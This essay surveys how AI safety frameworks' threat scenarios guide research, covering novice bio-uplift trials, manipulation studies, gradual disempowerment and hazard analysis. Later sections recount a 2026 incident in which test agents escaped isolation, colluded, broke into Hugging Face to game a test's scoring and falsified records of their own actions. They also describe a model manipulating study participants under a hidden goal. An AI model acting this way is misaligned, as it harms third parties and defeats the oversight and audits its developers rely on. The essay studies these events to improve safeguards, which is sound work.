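The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, compares models' biology skills with those of PhD-level experts. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Its internal studies found that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", but some novices can succeed without AI too, so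 this finding alone doesn't show that AI helped.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small version of the full experiment, run at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a safe three-day exercise with bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If one person in each group had had the opposite result, the groups would have tied. A specialist also helped participants who got stuck, so the exercise was easier than working alone.

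*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. For eight weeks, participants spent four hours a day in an equipped laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They were told what to achieve but not how. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

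On the main measure, five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

This result is surprising but weak, because very few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, or about 14 people against 31. The actual counts were five and four, which are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had really doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

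The detailed results showed signs of a modest benefit. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, which is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, more people with AI than without it completed 21 of them. An analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their planned one, so it deserves less weight.

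During the trial, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

Using the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies frequent bad advice from the models as a cause of the 2025 trial's result. Many readers had taken the result as evidence that biology depends on practical know-how that nobody can get from text. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having passed a planning step in one of the tasks, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes, so the 2025 trial is poor evidence about the models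 now on sale.

### What precision bought

The novice scenario was precise enough that people's predictions about it could be tested. While the trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | With AI |
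|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each group's median forecast was that AI would help, but it didn't measurably help anyone finish. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, though the groups were small and the ranking might not hold up in another study.

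Three months later, after learning the result, 65 of the forecasters took a second survey. Twenty-six lowered their earlier estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which probably accounts for some of the change.

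Parry and colleagues also asked people how future results would change their estimates. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it in a repeat of the trial, the median estimate for an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. So people who disagreed about the danger had said in advance which evidence would change their estimates and by roughly how much. It is hard to imagine getting similar commitments about whether AI is weakening public institutions, because an eight-week trial couldn't produce the evidence.

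A precise scenario can also help a company decide when to act. Anthropic tested how much Claude helped novices with acquiring biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues report that the results contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Opus 4 was also one of the models in the later laboratory trial, where AI made no clear difference to whether people finished. The two findings don't conflict, since planning an attack and doing laboratory work are different tasks. Still, the company imposed the safeguards before anyone had run a large laboratory trial.

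That order was probably right. The trial's co-author recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters take months to develop and improve with use. Large trials are also too slow to help a company decide whether to release a particular model. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the Boston trial. METR proposes running big trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted.

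Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for precision on a more basic ground, that "uplift" has no clear meaning until somebody describes the attacker. Researchers might measure uplift for a lone novice with poor equipment by counting how many people finish within a time limit, but for a different attacker they might need to measure how much that attacker can produce. The paper also recommends testing with equipment the attacker could plausibly get, because the chatbot in early sessions kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. It advises researchers to be explicit about the attacker's aims and resources while keeping the scenario fairly abstract.

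### The people outside the scenario

Both laboratory trials tested novices. The larger trial's co-author stresses that it directly addressed only one threat model, and that studies of expert teams working on new designs are also needed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) likewise observes that many researchers and policymakers concentrate on how much AI can help non-experts. It also warns biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to stop an attacker, so it treats novices as a concern too.

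Experts may gain more from AI than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that the size of any uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They are also better placed to spot a bad answer.

The few known real cases fit this concern. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five. That the work "could have" supported weapons does not establish what the scientists intended, and five cases from one company are too few to show how common such users are. Monitoring may also detect a scientist's detailed questions more easily than a beginner's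 vague ones. But these users had skills that the people in the trials lacked, so a low completion rate among Boston undergraduates is no reason to worry less about them.

The wording of the frameworks can't fully explain this gap. OpenAI's framework covers help to experts at its highest threshold, and Anthropic's covers well-funded teams. If researchers had worked through the frameworks' scenarios, we would expect some laboratory trials with experts as well as novices.

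### Persuasion out, manipulation in

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks in opposite directions on a similar danger. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on whether naming a category attracts research. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion in April, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September.

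OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its Model Spec (the company's written rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. These measures might well prevent harm, but none of them is a pre-release test of how persuasive a model is. OpenAI's later document for regulators covers manipulation but has no risk tiers for it.

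*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. For some participants, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. For others, they gave it no instruction to manipulate and told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. Afterwards everyone rated their view again and decided whether to back it with a commitment and with money.

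The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it could change what people believed and did. The results differed by topic and country. How often the model tried to manipulate people didn't reliably predict how often it succeeded, so a company that counted only manipulative phrases in transcripts could misjudge the danger.

These experiments were designed to detect small harms, since research ethics ruled out causing serious ones. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that slight harm to individuals could add up to large harm across a society. That is close to a diffuse risk, and it received a well-funded test after the company named it and added it to its framework. But the test covered only short conversations with one model, so it can't show how years of such conversations with many models would affect public debate.

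At first sight, the contrast between the companies supports the idea that research follows the list. The timing makes this less certain:

- Google DeepMind's researchers had published a taxonomy of AI manipulation in 2024, a year before the framework mentioned it.
- The first results appeared with Gemini 3 Pro before the end of 2025. Nine studies on this scale take a good deal of preparation, so the work had probably begun before September.
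- The EU code named harmful manipulation in 2025, which gave every developer that signed it a reason to study the subject, whatever its own framework said.

OpenAI's decision also didn't stop other people from studying persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues describe experiments published in 2025 in which AI systems influenced voters in the US, Canada and Poland, and other experiments in which AI was more persuasive than people paid to persuade. A company's framework seems to affect which tests the company presents when it releases a model, but to have much less influence over academics who were already interested in the subject.

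### Did the scenarios lead the research?

There is documentary evidence that the Boston trial followed the named scenarios, at least in part. To explain why their question mattered, Hong and colleagues wrote that AI companies and governments had called AI-driven biological danger "one of the most important emerging risks to study", and cited documents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They designed the laboratory sessions to imitate a novice learning without outside help. They name two funders that each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members' frameworks describe such a novice. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. This is consistent with the earlier account from Google DeepMind's safety team, which judged threat models partly by whether they helped generate research.

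Research also influences the scenarios. The Forum says that companies sometimes run uplift studies to check their assumptions about bottlenecks, outside the schedule their frameworks require. If novices mostly fail because a model gives them bad advice, as the reanalysis suggests for part of the trial, then lab skill is a weaker barrier than the scenario implies, and the scenario should be revised. Research on manipulation came before the framework entry on it. Because scenarios and studies can each prompt the other, finding both on the same subject shows little about which led to which.

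The attention to biology and the focus on novices could also be responses to real danger. This reasonably explains the attention to biology, since a successful attack could kill a very large number of people and no company needs a detailed scenario to see that. It is a less convincing explanation for the focus on novices, because the only suspicious users Anthropic has described in this area were scientists. Still, novices vastly outnumber virologists, so a small increase in what they can do might matter a lot.

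Researchers may simply study whatever is easiest to measure. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. But METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so money isn't the main obstacle to running trials. The main obstacle is finding people who can run them. A trial with experts would be even harder, because they are difficult to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for original research, and the work could be dangerous. These difficulties explain the shortage of expert trials better than the wording of any framework does.

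Convenience and wording are hard to separate, though, because a company may list a danger only if it can be measured, as OpenAI does. A researcher who chooses a topic from such a list is choosing a danger that somebody has already judged testable. Companies can differ in this judgement. OpenAI dropped persuasion, for example, but Google DeepMind found a way to measure something close to it.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by changing only how a risk was described to AI systems that search other AI systems for harmful behaviour. The vaguest and the most precise descriptions both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. The researchers conclude that the person who writes the instructions limits which harms a test can find. Human research teams might respond differently, because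 they have careers and budgets to consider. The study measured how often attacks succeeded, and a tester could score well on that while missing every harm the instructions left out.

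## Can diffuse and unknown dangers be studied without a precise scenario?

To find harms that nobody has listed, researchers need a starting point other than a named attacker. Engineers can start from the losses they want to prevent, defence planners from a wide range of possible wars, and auditors from whatever looks odd. Gradual disempowerment is a hard test for all of these approaches because it has no attacker, date or central event.

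### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebels. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because economies and governments depend on human work. About 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and a government funded by its citizens' taxes has a strong reason to keep them productive and cooperative.

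If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, they lose the influence that came from being needed. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. States face similar competition, and a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

The obvious remedies can make matters worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would rely on the government for money when it no longer needed them.

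Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In "relative" disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but have less and less say in what their economy and government do. In "absolute" disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Much of this depends on the claim that institutions treat people well because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and tend to respond less to their citizens. Norway has remained a democracy since finding oil, but most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so this counterexample doesn't show what would happen if they didn't.

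### Would it get into a safety framework?

The five criteria that OpenAI uses to choose its Tracked Categories give mixed results.

| Criterion | Does gradual disempowerment meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably. There is a causal pathway to severe harm, though critics dispute parts of it. |
| Measurable | No. A model's test scores can't show how far institutions will come to rely on it. |
| Severe | Only the absolute form. People who are rich but powerless have suffered no deaths, injuries or economic damage. |
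| Net new | Yes. With the tools of 2021, companies and governments still needed people. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes, if the loss of influence is permanent. |

Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if nobody is poorer, but OpenAI measures severity only by casualties and money. A better way to measure the danger would therefore not be enough to get its milder form, in which people lose influence but not lives or money, onto OpenAI's list.

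California's single-incident rule would exclude both forms, while the EU code's search for risks to society as a whole could include them.

### Trying to measure it

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and estimating what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also suggest measuring how much popular content people still create and how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them. Some of these trends are easier to measure than to interpret. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and company records would show a human decision even if a director approved whatever the software recommended.

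*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures a smaller danger, "situational disempowerment", in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. This is when a conversation could lead someone to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. It was more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle, and it became more common over time. Users also rated these conversations higher, so a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse.

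Even a rate below one in 1,000 can involve many people. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, one in 1,000 would be 100,000 conversations. But the researchers could see only what people typed, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked a chatbot to write a difficult message to their partner rewrote it before sending it. The conversations are also only indirect evidence about society as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well, but the conversations can't show whether this is happening.

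Some critics think the idea of gradual disempowerment is still too vague. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that it needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, even for military AI alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that any assessment depends on which forms of influence matter. For example, two analysts who agree on every fact about a country where people vote but AI drafts the laws could still give it different scores, such as 0.8 and 0.3.

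Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues do answer the related objection that people would notice and resist, by arguing that competitors would displace those who resisted. Their answer is stronger for companies in a competitive market than for institutions such as courts.

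Kulveit and colleagues also concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They expect legal limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable the forbidden work is, the more people gain by getting around the rules. A sympathetic blog post, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, reaches the same conclusion about solutions.

These dangers are vague mostly in their outcome, though. Political scientists could already study whether governments become less responsive as taxes on wages supply less of their revenue. A company couldn't use the result to decide whether to release a model, but that is a weak reason not to study the question.

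### Starting from the loss

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) because accidents can happen when every part of a system works as designed. An analyst using STPA goes through these steps:

1. List the losses that nobody would accept.
2. Identify hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
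3. Draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming back up.
4. Ask how each command could cause a hazard. Somebody might fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon.
5. Work out what could lead them to do that.

The analyst still ends up with scenarios, but doesn't have to start with an attacker or a broken part. At Three Mile Island, for example, the dangerous command was to cut the flow of emergency water, and the operators gave it because of a misleading instrument combined with their training.

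Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to an existing threat scenario and found causes that less structured analysis might miss. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, started without one. They used public documents to model a typical AI company whose engineers use an AI coding agent, which writes and runs code by itself. One loss they wanted to prevent was people losing control of the company's code and computers.

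One hazard was that the safeguards might be too weak for the model. Staff could contribute by shutting an agent down too late, because the warning reached them slowly or the company took too long to decide. Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in companies' published rules. They found nobody named as responsible for pausing or restricting a system. They also found a named person who could expand a system's use, but nobody named who could reduce it. Companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly.

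A third method, functional resonance analysis, is the most relevant to slow dangers because it starts from people doing their jobs normally. For example, over several months, managers might grant exceptions to security rules, engineers might remove alerts that never catch anything, and reviewers might have more AI-written code to check. Each of these changes is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards.

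In a hypothetical system with three independent checks that each miss 10% of problems, one problem in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If each check gradually worsens until it misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get through, even though no check has failed outright.

Something like gradual disempowerment could happen inside a single company, where it would be much easier to measure. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of security exceptions, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and how long it takes someone to act on an alert. A researcher with access to a company's records could check whether these were getting worse.

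Carlucci and colleagues had no such access, so they couldn't confirm that any of these problems exist. They accept that other analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They also left losses to society out of the main analysis, because including them would have made it too diffuse to produce useful requirements. Applying STPA to a whole country would be harder still, since it is unclear who would be in charge of the controls.

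### What the Hugging Face break-in says about foresight

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in computing environments that were supposed to be isolated. Some of the AI agents reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI had anticipated some of this in its 2025 framework.

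| | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | The break-in, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | A model with strong hacking ability and autonomy could bypass isolation or monitoring | Agents bypassed isolation |
| Direction | A model could carry out a long attack without human direction | No person directed the attack |
| Target | Military and industrial systems, or OpenAI's own | OpenAI's own systems and another company's |
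| Cooperation | A model might collude with the models overseeing it | Agents working on separate tasks cooperated with one another |
| Motive | Unspecified | To pass a test |

Old predictions can easily get too much credit for matching a recent event, and OpenAI's category "Undermining Safeguards" is so broad that almost any escape would fit it. Still, OpenAI had described a model getting past its isolation and monitoring, and had warned that this could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

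OpenAI was less well prepared for a break-in during internal tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not extended the safeguards on its released products to all its internal tests. The company monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests where the break-in happened. Engineers had deliberately reduced the safeguards in those tests to find out what the models could do. Companies use this kind of test to check for a named danger, so a framework that concentrates on what to do after a model crosses a threshold can miss the risk created by testing for that threshold.

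The motive also didn't fit the usual picture of an attacker. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. The agents also misunderstood the scoring, so the attack didn't improve their results. One of METR's investigators later wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

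An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July didn't know how significant the May activity was. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy think tank IAPS, cites media reports that somebody had warned the company its training approach could lead to such an incident. As before the Three Mile Island accident, there was a warning, but it didn't change what the people in charge did.

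The study by Carlucci and colleagues came out in June and is a small test of the loss-led approach, which did fairly well. They identified safeguards too weak for the model, late warnings and the lack of a named person with authority to pause a system. In August, OpenAI promised clearer rules about when to raise concerns and who can stop a run. But Carlucci and colleagues modelled ordinary coding work with one agent, not hundreds of agents cooperating. They also considered a way for data to leak out as a side effect of an agent's work, but dropped it as unrealistic given the safeguards they assumed. The month after the study came out, OpenAI's agents got past their isolation and took some private data from Hugging Face.

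The damage was limited. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and the break-in fell far short of its definition of severe harm. Even so, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and rewrote many of its rules.

### Preparing for a range of cases

In the 1990s the US military planned largely around two wars, typically against Iraq and North Korea. Its 2001 defence review moved towards what it called a capabilities-based approach, which focused more on how an enemy might fight than on who it would be. The following year, Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, explained how to do this. Planners take a familiar war and vary its details, such as how much warning they get, which allies help and what weapons the enemy has. They look for combinations in which their forces fail, then compare possible purchases by their cost and how well they perform across the whole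 range of cases.

OpenAI's new rules follow some of the same logic. Before the break-in, the company prioritized monitoring the work it considered riskiest. In August, it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the rule depends on what the model can do and what it has access to, nobody needs to have thought of a particular attack. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

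In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further measures. Training now takes place offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). A quick way to stop a model is useful whether the model is attacking another company, deleting files or doing something nobody has a name for.

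OpenAI tested its monitoring on records of the break-in and found that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the same incident, so they would probably do worse on a new problem. A fairer test would use incidents that the people building the monitors had never seen.

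Capabilities-based planning also depends on planners choosing a wide enough range. The new approach did not leave American forces well prepared for the insurgency in Iraq after 2003. But if planners make the range too wide, they can justify almost any purchase, because it would help in some imaginable war.

OpenAI's range consists of things AI agents might do on computers, so its new rules would do little about gradual disempowerment. A similar approach could still help institutions keep some control. A tax office, for example, could practise running for a week without its AI systems. If it couldn't process returns or explain its own decisions, it would have found a dangerous dependence without needing to predict how it might cause harm.

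### Looking for surprises

An open-ended audit starts with access to a model and no list of faults to look for. Auditors talk to the model, look through its training data and internal activity if they can, and follow up anything strange. Then they try to work out whether the strange behaviour is an isolated mistake or part of a pattern.

Such an audit is hard to judge if nobody knows what there was to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking four teams what was wrong with it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth failed, but it could only query the model and could not see its training data or internal workings. This suggests that access matters a great deal, though the teams knew there was something to find, and real auditors usually don't know whether there is.

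Auditors can also study what models have already done. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the break-in, along with about 1,300 very long records of agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't read everything, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They found that the agents under investigation had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR assessed contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. The investigators would not have known to look for this from a list of hacking abilities. But falsification is also a serious weakness of the method, because a model that gets better at changing its records can hide unexpected behavior from auditors.

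Some developers now publish the unexpected behaviour they find in their models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track and disclose such behaviour, and came with six reports from the previous six months. A behaviour doesn't have to match a threat scenario to be reported. But the company chooses what to publish, so outsiders can't infer from six reports how common such behaviour is.

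Monitoring real use, as in the study of Claude conversations, reveals requests that no tester would think of. It works best when the harm shows up in the conversation. If a million people each use AI to apply for the same few jobs, every conversation may look helpful, and any harm will be in the job market. A company that sees only its own users will also miss what happens when they use several companies' models.

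### Spreading effort too thin

Broad methods can produce more worries than anyone has time to investigate. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in companies' public rules, but didn't rank the hazards they identified because they had no data on likelihood or severity. A five-person safety team would have to choose among these hazards, and might well fall back on the threats it already knew. By contrast, the researchers who ran the laboratory trials with novices knew what to measure, and their results changed some forecasters' estimates.

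A more fundamental criticism is that no result would show that broad work had failed. If an audit finds nothing, the model may be safe or the auditors may have missed something. One way to tell the difference is to hide a known problem in the model and see whether the auditors find it. Another is to have two teams search independently and compare how much their findings overlap, a method software engineers borrowed from ecologists who count wild animals.

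Say one team finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably finds about half of all problems. The estimated total is then

(20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 problems, so about five are still undiscovered. This works only if the teams are independent and every problem is about equally easy to find. If both teams use the same tools, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the estimate will be too low. Even so, the method gives a number that later discoveries can show to be wrong.

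Gradual disempowerment is harder to test this way because it hasn't happened to any society yet. Its proponents could still state in advance what would count against it. Suppose AI takes over most office work in some country, and ten years later wages still make up about the same share of the economy as before, voters still remove unpopular governments, and citizens can still get officials to reverse bad decisions. That should make people less confident in the theory. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of this kind but don't say what results would change their minds.

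### Setting effort aside for unlisted dangers

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls for a category for unknown dangers. Even without a capability threshold, that category could have its own staff, computing power and reporting deadline. Disease X similarly gave vaccine funders a reason to pay for general-purpose technology. OpenAI now describes general techniques against unforeseen misalignment as a priority, but it doesn't commit a fixed share of its safety budget to them.

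The right size for that share is mostly guesswork. A company could count how many of its recent incidents fell outside its threat models when they happened. If three out of ten did, it might start by reserving 30% of its effort. That would probably be too much if its work on listed dangers had prevented many other incidents, because those would be missing from the count. It could be too little if one of the three surprises had done more damage than the other nine incidents combined.

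Outsiders would need better records to check the calculation. IAPS notes that the US has no federal requirement to report incidents involving internal models, and recommends more secure sharing of information between companies and government. If companies also recorded whether an existing threat model covered each incident, and did so before investigators had time to reinterpret the model, researchers could see how often the lists fail and which kinds of danger they tend to miss. Those records would still help little with slow harms, which may never produce an incident to report.
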